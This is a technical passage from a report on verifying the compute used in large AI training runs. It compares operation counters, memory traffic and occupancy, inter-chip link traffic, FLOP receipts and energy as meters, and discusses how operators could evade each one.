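The H100 needs counters on its general lanes because the alternative, assuming they run at full peak for all active time, is too inaccurate. That assumption would add 1.3 × 10^25 operations to the reference run, bringing the total to 5.1 × 10^25. On Rubin, the same assumption would add little. Even if Rubin's 16-bit lanes are twice as fast as its 32-bit ones, as on the H100, their peak is less than 4% of what the matrix units perform at 40% utilisation in 8-bit formats.

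| Part | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, all floating-point formats | count | count |
| Matrix units, integer formats | count | count |
| Sparse matrix instructions | count at full size | count at full size |
| General and integer lanes | count multiplications and additions, but only multiplications for integers | add a fixed allowance for active time |
| Special-function units | leave out | leave out |
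| Network switches and CPUs | leave out | leave out |
| Separate inference chips | own meter, if rollouts count | own meter, if rollouts count |

The counters themselves should take up little space. If a 64-bit counter needs roughly 5,000 transistors, eight in every SM of an H100 would use 5.3 million, less than 0.01% of the chip's 80 billion. Some of the circuitry already exists. NVIDIA says an operator can divide an H100 into as many as seven partitions, each with its own performance monitors.

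Design and testing would probably cost more than the silicon. The maker has to connect the counters to every relevant instruction and check the multipliers, then repeat much of this work when the next generation adds a format. Published estimates of one to four years cover whole security mechanisms, so they are only a loose guide to how long a counter alone would take. To reduce the risk of mistakes, the meter could count any unrecognised matrix instruction at the chip's highest rate. If the maker forgot a format, the reading would then be too high, which would give the developer a reason to report the error.

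## Memory traffic and memory occupancy

Every arithmetic unit on an AI chip gets its data from HBM, whatever number format it uses. A meter on that memory would therefore need no list of instructions and multipliers, and it would still cover formats its designers forgot. It could record traffic, the number of bytes moved to and from HBM, or occupancy, the number of bytes held there. Large training runs need a lot of both, but neither is easy to convert into a number of operations.

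### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It is high for large matrix multiplications, which use every number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format, so the intensity is n/3. For matrices 4,096 wide, that is 1,365 FLOP per byte. Adding two lists of numbers in the same format takes one FLOP for every six bytes moved.

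The roofline model uses intensity to predict whether arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed:

highest speed = peak rate or (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity), whichever is lower

The two limits meet at the chip's balance point, which is its peak rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For the reference chip, this is 10^15 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12), or about 299 FLOP per byte. A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound, because the matrix units wait for data, while one with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

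| Work | FLOP per byte | Highest speed on the reference chip |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text for one user | 1–2 | 0.3–0.7% of peak |
| Reference run, lowest possible average | 119 | 40% of peak |
| Balance point | 299 | peak |
| Multiplying 4,096-wide matrices | up to 1,365 | peak |

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the range for generating text. Serving many users at once raises this range, because the chip uses each weight it reads for several tokens.

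The balance point can differ between versions of the same chip and between number formats. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at 214 FLOP per byte for the H100 NVL, which has faster memory and a lower peak compute rate than the standard H100. In 8-bit formats, the standard H100's balance point rises to about 590. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another.

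*Compression Trinity* (2026) classifies pre-training as compute-bound, but this is true only on average. On AMD's MI300X chips, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) found that the speed of memory limits normalisation, activation functions and attention over short contexts. Attention tends to become compute-bound only once contexts reach around 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### What traffic shows about the reference run

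One chip's memory can move at most 2 × 10^19 bytes in 6 million seconds. The chip performs 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run must average at least 119 FLOP per byte moved. This minimum is 40% of the balance point because the run's utilisation is 40%.

Traffic also has a minimum, though it is very low. Each chip's share of the weights is 6.25 GB, about a hundred times the 60 MB cache of an H100 NVL, so the chip has to read them from HBM at least twice per step, for the forward and backward passes. The optimiser adds about 16 bytes per parameter (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026, *FORGE*), or 50 GB per step for the chip's 3.1 billion parameters. Over a million steps, the weight reads and optimiser traffic add up to about 6 × 10^16 bytes, or 0.3% of the maximum. Activations probably add much more, but how much depends on the software.

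### Same arithmetic, different traffic

Kernel fusion is one way software changes traffic. A model normally runs as a series of kernels, each writing its result to HBM for the next one to read. Fusion combines several kernels into one, so the intermediate results stay on the chip. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jangda, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) applies fusion to a part of the model in which two matrix multiplications feed an element-wise operation. It calculates the intensity on an H100 for layers with the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

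| Model | Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte, separate kernels | FLOP per byte, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 256 | 147 | 219 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 4,096 | 319 | 1,107 |
| 72 billion parameters | 256 | 237 | 251 |
| 72 billion parameters | 4,096 | 1,766 | 3,105 |

In the second row, fusion removes 71% of the traffic without changing the amount of arithmetic. Batch size has an even larger effect. In the 72-billion-parameter model, processing 16 times as many tokens together takes 16 times the arithmetic but, without fusion, only 2.1 times the traffic, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. A developer who trains on the same data in larger batches can therefore do the same arithmetic while moving fewer bytes.

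A chip in the reference run would move 1.6 × 10^19 bytes at the lowest intensity in the table and 7.7 × 10^17 bytes, or 21 times less, at the highest. These figures are for the forward pass. Fusion would save less traffic in training if the backward pass needed the intermediate results. The chip could recompute those results instead of storing them, but it would then perform more operations while moving fewer bytes.

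*Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) counted HBM bytes on an H100 for several versions of the same attention calculation. One version of the backward pass moved 1.3 to 3.1 times as much data as the proposed method because it added up its results in HBM. Another read the same values repeatedly, but its HBM traffic barely changed because the chip's caches supplied the repeats. A third recomputed values instead of storing them, which took more arithmetic but moved only 4 to 19% as much data for two types of attention.

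To check a limit on training, the verifier needs an upper bound on operations, so it would have to multiply the traffic by the highest intensity the operator could achieve. At 3,000 FLOP per byte, a chip that used a tenth of its memory bandwidth could have performed 6 × 10^21 FLOP during the reference run, which is already its peak bound. Counting traffic would therefore give a tighter bound than active time only if the memory was almost idle.

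Another problem with metering memory traffic is that developers will keep reducing it whether or not anyone meters it, because less traffic usually makes a program faster. Jangda and colleagues' fused kernels, for example, ran up to 2.47 times as fast as the standard ones. Moving matrix work to a chip's slower lanes, by contrast, slows the program down.

### Occupancy and the size of the model

Occupancy looks more promising at first, because training needs much more memory per parameter than inference. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, broke down the requirement for mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps more precise 32-bit copies for the updates. With Adam, a common optimiser, each parameter needs:

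| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient (how the weight should change) | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of its square | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. By this count, the model in the reference run needs 6.4 TB, or 50 GB per chip when spread over 128 chips, which leaves 30 GB per chip for activations. Serving the same model takes only 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, or 6.25 GB per chip if 128 chips share it.

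If the verifier knew that 128 chips shared one copy and that training used 16 bytes per parameter, it could work out the model's size from the 50 GB. But the number of chips sharing a copy and the number of bytes per parameter both depend on the operator's choices.

| Use of the 400-billion-parameter model | Bytes per parameter | Chips sharing the data | GB per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, standard | 16 | 128 | 50 |
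| Training, compressed | 7 | 128 | 22 |
| Training, split across the whole run | 16 | 16,000 | 0.4 |
| Serving | 2 | 128 | 6.25 |
| Serving | 2 | 16 | 50 |

The compressed figure comes from *FlashOptim*, in which Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stored the optimiser's records in 8-bit formats and the weights in 24 bits, and found no measurable loss of quality or speed. Applying each gradient as soon as the chip has calculated it saves another two bytes, but this doesn't work when a developer adds up gradients over several batches before updating the weights.

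The 0.4 GB figure assumes Rajbhandari and colleagues' method of dividing the weights, gradients and optimiser records among all the chips, instead of storing a full set for each of the 125 copies. The chips fetch the weights they need from one another, which raises communication by about half. They also need memory to hold the fetched weights, so actual occupancy would be higher.

Kukreja and colleagues compared a dozen training methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a single chip with 141 GB of memory. Peak occupancy ranged from 23.6 to 64.6 GB. Dividing these figures by 16 bytes per parameter would suggest a model of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the model had 8 billion. The method with the lowest occupancy was very slow, but their own method, which never stores the gradients in HBM, used 22% less memory than ordinary Adam and was 1.5 times as fast.

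Activations make memory occupancy even harder to interpret. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model that needs about 60 GB for activations, or about 8 GB if the chip recomputes most of them instead of storing them. Recomputation lowers occupancy but raises the operation count.

Memory occupancy can show, at best, how large a model a chip might be training. It can't show how much training the chip has done, because the reference run takes up as much memory after its tenth step as after its millionth. The usual formula for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so even a perfect estimate of the model's size would leave the number of tokens unknown.

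### Why a full memory proves little

As the table shows, serving the reference model from 16 chips takes 50 GB of memory per chip for the weights, as much per chip as training it on 128. Inference software then fills most of the remaining memory. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

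Serving programs commonly reserve memory when they start, before any user has sent a query. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, also keeps memory reserved after a program has finished with it, because allocating new memory on the chip is slow. The chip's occupancy reading includes this reserved space, so a server with no users can look as full as one in the middle of a training run.

### How scientific users compare

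A memory meter would also have to work on the many data-centre GPUs that do no AI work. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Maryland, analysed 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter's A100 chips in March 2025. Perlmutter is a US supercomputer for open scientific research. The study matched DCGM readings, taken every ten seconds, with the machine's job records, and left out staff jobs, jobs under three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPUs.

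For each reading, they estimated arithmetic speed by multiplying the activity of the arithmetic units by their peak rate, and memory traffic by multiplying memory activity by bandwidth. They divided arithmetic speed by traffic to get the intensity, which they compared with the chip's balance point. They counted a job as memory-bound if most of its readings fell below that point, and 81% of jobs met this test.

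The study also measured memory occupancy on Perlmutter, where some chips have 40 GB of HBM and others have 80 GB. Of the 2,947 jobs whose users had specifically asked for 80 GB, 55% peaked at half of that or less, and 17% used more than 90%. Readings every ten seconds can miss short peaks, so the true peaks may be somewhat higher.

The 81% is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses. In 44% of the jobs, the 64-bit lanes were the only floating-point units with significant activity. However, Cankur and colleagues report similar proportions for the other units. The memory-bound label also doesn't show how busy the memory was, because it depends on a ratio. A chip that did little arithmetic would count as memory-bound if it moved slightly more data than its balance point allows for that much arithmetic.

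This result means that a traffic meter would be most misleading for scientific users. If a laboratory ran simulations on 16,000 reference chips for 69 days, with the memory fully busy and one FLOP performed per byte, the chips would do 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A verifier who converted their traffic at 119 FLOP per byte would get 3.84 × 10^25, the size of the reference run and well over the EU's threshold. Counting operations on the matrix units would avoid this error.

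An alarm triggered by full memory would also flag the wrong jobs. It would go off for about 500 of the 2,947 jobs on Perlmutter, but would miss a training run that its operator had spread over enough chips that none had full memory.

### A monitor in the memory package

A monitor inside the HBM could do more than count bytes. HBM comes in stacks of memory chips, which have had little or no computing ability of their own. Petrie and Aarne note that Samsung and other large makers are trying to add small processors to them, so that some calculations could happen without the data leaving the stack. These processors could also run a verifier's checks.

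Petrie and Aarne see several advantages in this location. All leading AI chips need HBM, which is hard to manufacture, so an operator could not easily find an unmonitored substitute. A memory stack is also simpler than a GPU and varies less between makers, so one monitor design might work with many chips. The monitor would also have direct access to the weights and other data.

With that access, the monitor could make the fingerprints of memory contents that Shavit's scheme requires. Reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes at least 24 milliseconds, a small fraction of the reference run's six-second step. The monitor could also check an operation count by repeating a small part of the work, as an interlock could, with the advantage of reading the inputs and results directly from memory.

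Fusion is a problem for this idea too. The monitor can record only data that reaches the memory, and a fused kernel's intermediate results never reach it. With Kukreja and colleagues' method, for instance, the monitor would find new weights and optimiser records but no gradients, so it would have to repeat a longer chain of calculations to check those weights and records. The H100's memory is also divided into five stacks, so monitors in different stacks would have to work together if a matrix was spread across them.

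The monitor would have to keep up with the memory without slowing it down. It would also handle the developer's most valuable secrets unencrypted. If the processor encrypted them, the monitor could no longer check the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest detailed logs could stay on the device until an incident, or reach a regulator only after a delay, when the secrets in them are worth less.

### Testing whether memory is free

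Monfared and colleagues propose a test that needs no trusted hardware on the chip. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator must leave there. The verifier then sends new random numbers at unpredictable times, at most two minutes apart in their experiments. The chip has to combine each number with the stored data in a calculation that depends on fast memory access, and return the result. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the result arrives late.

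On an H100 with a 60 GB block of data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, enough to separate the two cases easily. The researchers also ran language models on the chip during the test. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, pushed part of the block out of HBM and caused a visible delay. The test used almost no power, and models that fitted into the remaining space ran at nearly full speed. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a late answer and did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag or clear an operator.

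The test's 60 GB block leaves 20 GB free on an 80 GB chip, which is too little for the reference run in its usual arrangement. But the run's 6.4 TB would fit, not counting activations, if 320 chips shared each copy instead of 128, and compression would reduce the number of chips needed. Any chip of the same model can also give a valid answer, so the test can't establish which one holds the data. It seems most useful for confirming that chips an operator has declared idle are not running a large model. It can't measure training, and few operators would give up three-quarters of the memory on chips they were using.

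### Traffic and occupancy as meters

Neither memory traffic nor memory occupancy reliably tracks training compute. For a given number of operations, ordinary software choices can change the traffic by a factor of 20 or more, while active cycles on large matrices vary by a few per cent. Occupancy is the amount of memory in use at a given moment, so it doesn't accumulate as training proceeds.

Protecting the counter from tampering would not help much, because an operator can lower either reading with published software that many developers use anyway. An operator can just as easily raise the readings by copying data back and forth or reserving memory that a program doesn't need, which matters if the operator wants training to look like some other kind of work.

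Both signals do better on privacy, as long as the chip reports only one number for the whole run. Dividing the operation count by total traffic gives the average arithmetic intensity, which hints at how good the developer's software is. Peak occupancy reveals a little about how the developer divided up the model. Frequent readings of memory traffic are a greater privacy risk because they can expose parts of the model's architecture.

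If a meter includes memory readings, total traffic is a better choice than occupancy. The chip already measures memory activity, and keeping a running total would need only one more register. The total could help roughly check an operation count, since a chip can't do memory-bound work faster than its memory supplies the data. Occupancy is worth recording mainly when the operator has made a specific claim about it, such as that the memory on a group of chips is empty.

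## Bytes sent between chips

A model with 400 billion parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips in the reference run have to exchange data at every step. AI chips already measure the traffic on their links. A verifier could also measure it on the cables outside the chips, which isn't possible for operations or memory traffic. But the number of bytes depends heavily on how the developer divides the work between the chips.

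### What the chips send

Developers of large models usually combine several ways of dividing training among chips. With data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch. The copies then average their gradients so they all update their weights identically. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among several chips, which must combine their partial results before continuing.

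Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Each chip passes activations to the next one in the forward pass and gets error signals back in the backward pass. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, spreads the model's sub-networks, called experts, over many chips. Each token's activations go to the chips that hold the experts selected for that token, and the results are sent back.

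Suppose the model in the reference run has 128 layers and a width of 16,000, which gives about 400 billion parameters. Each copy of the model is spread over 16 groups of eight chips. Each group holds eight layers and splits every matrix in them across its eight chips.

| Parallelism | What the chips exchange | Sent per chip in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | gradients | 12 GB |
| Tensor | partial results within each layer | 230 GB |
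| Pipeline | activations and errors between groups of layers | 1 GB |
| Expert | activations of individual tokens | none (dense model) |

The tensor figure is large because it grows with the number of tokens. Each copy processes 128,000 tokens per step, whose activations at one layer take up 4.1 GB in a 16-bit format. In a common arrangement, the chips combine results of this size four times per layer. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack, where the links are fastest. Splitting each matrix among four chips instead of eight, with twice as many groups, would reduce the 230 GB to about 98 GB.

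### Why bytes can't be converted to FLOP

Chips commonly average gradients in a ring. Each chip passes pieces of data to its neighbour, and every piece travels around the ring almost twice, once to add up the values and once to deliver the totals. This gives:

bytes sent per step = 2 × (copies − 1) ÷ copies × parameters per chip × bytes per value

With 125 copies, 3.1 billion parameters per chip and two bytes per value, each chip sends 12.4 GB per step. Over a million steps, that is 12.4 petabytes (PB), or 1.24 × 10^16 bytes. The developer could change this figure in several ways without changing the model, the data or the 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP.

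| Reference run with | Gradient data sent per chip |
|---|---|
| no changes | 12.4 PB |
| 32-bit gradients | 24.8 PB |
| 8-bit gradients | 6.2 PB |
| batches twice as large | 6.2 PB |
| 50 copies of 320 chips each | 4.9 PB |
| 8-bit gradients, larger batches and 50 copies | 1.2 PB |

Larger batches reduce traffic because the run needs fewer steps. Switches that add up gradients in transit would also roughly halve the bytes each chip sends.

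Dividing the usual formula for training compute by the total gradient traffic gives the conversion factor:

FLOP per byte = 3 × tokens per step ÷ ((copies − 1) × bytes per value)

For the reference run, this factor is about 194,000 FLOP per byte. The size of the model cancels out, so the verifier would need to know only the batch size, the number of copies and the number format. But the operator chooses all three and may want to keep them secret. A counter that also included tensor traffic would need a different factor, about 10,000 FLOP per byte in the layout above.

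### Training with rare synchronisation

Averaging gradients at every step requires fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways for chips to communicate much less often during training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on users' devices. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers adapted it to language models and called the method DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the overall change in its weights. The method averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to the groups. If the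 groups exchange updates every 100 steps, they communicate about 100 times less often than if they averaged their gradients at every step, but the combined update is of lower quality.

A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, which also lowers the peak traffic. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also let groups continue training when others were slow or had failed. They simulated a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s, while their method needed 0.84 Gbit/s.

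*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, with 2 to 5 Gbit/s of network capacity between them. It says training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods, but calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for the conventional method.

The largest well-documented run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants earned rewards for contributing and could join or leave at any time. Each was expected to have at least eight B200 chips. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits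 for its position. This reduces the data sent by a factor of 146 compared with sending every value in 32 bits. Each participant saves what it doesn't send and adds most of it to its next update. Exchanges took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Groups of chips | Steps between exchanges | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score, compared with ordinary training |
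|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 3 × 10^22 | 69.8, against 70.1 for the same model |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7, against 41.7 for LLaMA-2-7B |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B |

Only the first row is a controlled comparison. It uses an average of several text tests. The other rows use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and compare models trained on different data. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, but LLaMA-2-70B had almost twice as much training data.

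Researchers don't yet agree on how far they can compress the updates. In a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that cutting each value from 16 bits to 4 raised the error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 raised the error by 32%. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated long-distance links and found that a tiny network needed 5 bits per value once it was fully trained. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1 bit early in training. Values of 2 bits worked for Covenant-72B, a much larger model, probably because the groups saved what the compression left out.

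Some developers report even larger models. 0G says its DiLoCoX framework, published in 2025, scales to 107 billion parameters and communicates 357 times as efficiently as averaging at every step. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 48 A100 chips in five US data centres, at about 65% of the speed of training in one place. In earlier internet runs, according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Orion-100B splits each copy among participants, so the traffic inside a copy also crosses the internet.

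But a large model doesn't always mean a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 48 A100s would need two and a half years to match Covenant-72B's compute, and Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold, so these methods are unproven at the scale that legal limits cover. The trend in quality with longer training is encouraging for developers, though. In a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly worse than ordinary training on 26 billion tokens but slightly better on 1.3 trillion.

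### The reference run with one exchange per hundred steps

If the 125 copies in the reference run exchanged updates only every 100 steps, each chip would send 124 terabytes (TB) of updates instead of 12.4 PB. With 4-bit values, it would send 31 TB. Each chip would still send about 230 GB of tensor and pipeline traffic within its copy at every step.

No published run has synchronised as many as 125 groups this way. A more realistic plan would divide the run among five sites, each with 25 copies on 3,200 chips. The copies at each site would average their gradients at every step, so a counter on the chip would still record about 12 GB per step. The savings would appear only on the cables between sites. Each site would send 17 Gbit/s on average, or about 4 Gbit/s with 4-bit values, compared with 1,700 Gbit/s if the sites averaged gradients at every step. Four Gbit/s is within the range Google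 DeepMind used for its much smaller model.

Small data centres therefore matter more to a verifier than they used to. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government hiding a prohibited run could spread it over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. An operator can also easily reduce link bytes without breaking anything, by using published methods that have legitimate purposes. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that little training took place.

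### Which chips worked together

Link traffic can help distinguish one large training run from many small ones, which an operation counter can't do. Suppose the operator of the reference run claims to have trained 125 separate models on 128 chips each. Each model would have taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, and the operation counts would be the same as for one large run. But if the 125 groups exchange gigabytes of data with one another at every step, the claim is hard to believe.

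Petrie and Aarne give a similar example, in which a developer says that 80% of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model. Records of which servers exchange data could expose the false claim. The verifier would then add up the operation counts of the connected chips.

The number of connected chips is the minimum number that took part, because others may have contributed through rare exchanges or links that the verifier doesn't monitor. Determining this minimum requires some judgement, since chips may also exchange data for other reasons, such as loading files or serving a model together. The verifier also needs to know where the data went, not just the total bytes sent.

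Petrie and Aarne also propose that the operator list in advance which chips need to communicate. An outside authority could approve the list, and the guarantee processors beside the chips would then encrypt the traffic so that only approved recipients could read it. This would limit a run to a known set of chips.

Another option is to prevent separate groups of chips from working together. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links between the chips in each group of, for example, 128, but a very slow connection from the group to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to carry the text of a chatbot's answers but too slow for gradients.

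Compression makes this limit harder to set. In Covenant-72B's format, one copy of the reference model would need to send only 11 GB every 100 steps, or 18 MB per second. The same 128 chips could produce 51 MB per second of ordinary chatbot output, at 2,000 tokens per second per chip and about 200 bytes of packaging per token, so the limit would have to exclude most of the packaging. It should also cover incoming data, because each copy would need to receive about 2.3 GB per second of updates from the 124 others.

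### Counters on the chip and taps on the network

In the reference run, most of the tensor traffic would use NVLink, within a server, while most of the gradient and pipeline traffic would use the data-centre network. A tap on the network would therefore record only about 13 of the 243 GB that each chip sends per step. With larger racks, it would miss even more. If the optimiser records were compressed, a copy of the model could fit on a rack of 72 chips with 80 GB each, and only gradients would use the network outside the rack.

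A counter on the chip can cover both kinds of link, but the verifier has to trust the chip, and NVIDIA's existing readings give only the amount of traffic, not the recipient. A tap, which intercepts data between chips, can record both the amount and the recipient, and it needs no cooperation from the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues describe taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Both sides would inspect the taps before use, and a separate computer cluster that both sides trust would check whether the intercepted data matched the declared work. The most secure versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the intercepted data that the chips did only the declared work.

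*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. A gateway would hash this traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the original data. If the verifier later questions part of the traffic, the operator sends the data for that part to a secure facility, which checks it against the hash and can repeat the computation.

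Optical splitters let each side copy what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere with it, so the gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can check that nobody has altered them. The gateway also overwrites unused fields in the packets and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't hide messages in the fields or the timing.

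This protects the developer's secrets much better than giving the verifier a copy of the traffic. It would also record the exchanges in the five-site version of the reference run, where each site sends about 1.3 TB every ten minutes. The operator would have to store nearly 13 PB of outgoing data per site and be ready to explain it.

The gateway would not detect a run that stayed inside one data centre. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results out, but some data could still get through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. With 200,000 chips generating text at full capacity, this would come to 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out the reference model's 800 GB of weights in under two days. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway, but they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few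 months. They leave taps on the internal network to later work.

Traffic records can reveal confidential information even if they leave out the contents of the traffic. Totals for each link could show how the developer divided the model among the chips. A list of connected chips, without byte counts or times, would reveal less but would still help the verifier identify the run.

### FLOP receipts

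Infrequent synchronisation reduces the number of bytes sent between chips, but not the number of operations behind them. The guarantee-processor proposal makes use of this with receipts that attach an operation count to the data chips exchange.

Petrie and Aarne describe how this could work with an interlock on each chip's data path. The interlock keeps a log of the chips whose work could have influenced the data on its chip, with a FLOP count for each. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock puts the log in front of it. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. When the finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate based on the log.

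Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

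The log needs about 30 bytes per chip, or half a megabyte for the reference run. When the 125 copies of the model average their gradients in a ring, each piece of data is about 50 MB, so the log would add roughly 1% to that. For a million chips, the log would grow to 30 MB, and some chips might have to summarise the counts of whole groups. Switches that add up gradients would need interlocks too.

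Receipts show which chips' operations belong to a particular model, even if the chips are at different sites and exchange data only every 100 steps. Receipts don't replace an operation counter, because each interlock still needs an accurate count from its own chip. The detailed log would reveal how many chips took part and how many operations each one did, so a developer might want to disclose only that the total is below a limit.

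A dishonest developer could try to avoid the count by saving a partly trained model and later loading it as if it were ordinary outside data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the system could delay it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

Receipts also leave out work whose results a chip never sends. If a chip discards some of the synthetic data it generates, the operations it performed after its last transmission may not reach the model's log. The European Commission's total can include such work, so the developer would have to report it separately.

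## Energy, and how it fared against memory and link readings

Better software can cut the traffic between chips, or between a chip and its memory, by a factor of ten or more. It has much less effect on the energy of arithmetic, because every operation has to switch transistors. Energy is also the only quantity compared here for which NVIDIA's chips already report a running total, and a verifier can check that total with a meter outside the chip. But the energy per operation depends on the chip, the number format, the clock speed and even the numbers the chip multiplies, so converting joules to FLOP takes careful calibration.

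### Where the energy goes

Transistors use energy when they switch, and a little current leaks through them even when they don't. Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl (2026), in *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours*, a set of lecture slides, give the standard formula:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + voltage × leakage current

Activity is how much of the circuit switches in each cycle, and capacitance is how much charge that switching takes at a given voltage. The slides also list the energy of single events on 7-nanometre chips such as NVIDIA's A100. A picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules.

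| Event | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 8-bit integers | 0.07 |
| Adding two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.16 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.34 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 1.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory | 7.5 |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | 250–450 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from HBM therefore takes roughly 180 to 330 times as much energy as multiplying it. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, which spreads the energy of each fetch over many operations but doesn't eliminate it. At its rated power and peak speed, an A100 uses 1.28 pJ per 16-bit operation, about five times the average energy of the addition and the multiplication in the table. The rest goes to leakage, scheduling, distributing the clock signal, and fetching data and instructions.

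Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured how much of a B200's energy goes to moving data. In one large 8-bit matrix multiplication with PyTorch's default software, data movement used 17.9% of the energy: 8.0% for reads from the chip's main cache, 3.8% for reads from HBM, and the rest for traffic between the chip's two halves and into the SMs. The chip moved the data while it was calculating, so the movement used energy but added no time. A better kernel doing exactly the same arithmetic reduced the share to 12.6% and total energy by about 5.5%.

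### The reference run in joules

Each chip in the reference run draws 700 W for 6 million seconds, using 4.2 × 10^9 J. It performs 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, which is about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or 1.75 pJ per FLOP. All 16,000 chips together use 6.7 × 10^13 J, or 18.7 gigawatt-hours.

The 700 W figure is the chip's rated power, and chips may draw less in use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) recorded a maximum of 8.4 kW from a server with eight H100s during training, 18% below the server's rating, even though the GPUs were almost fully busy. If the chips in the reference run also drew 18% less than their rating, each would use 3.4 × 10^9 J. A verifier who still converted at 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule would estimate the run at 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.84 × 10^25.

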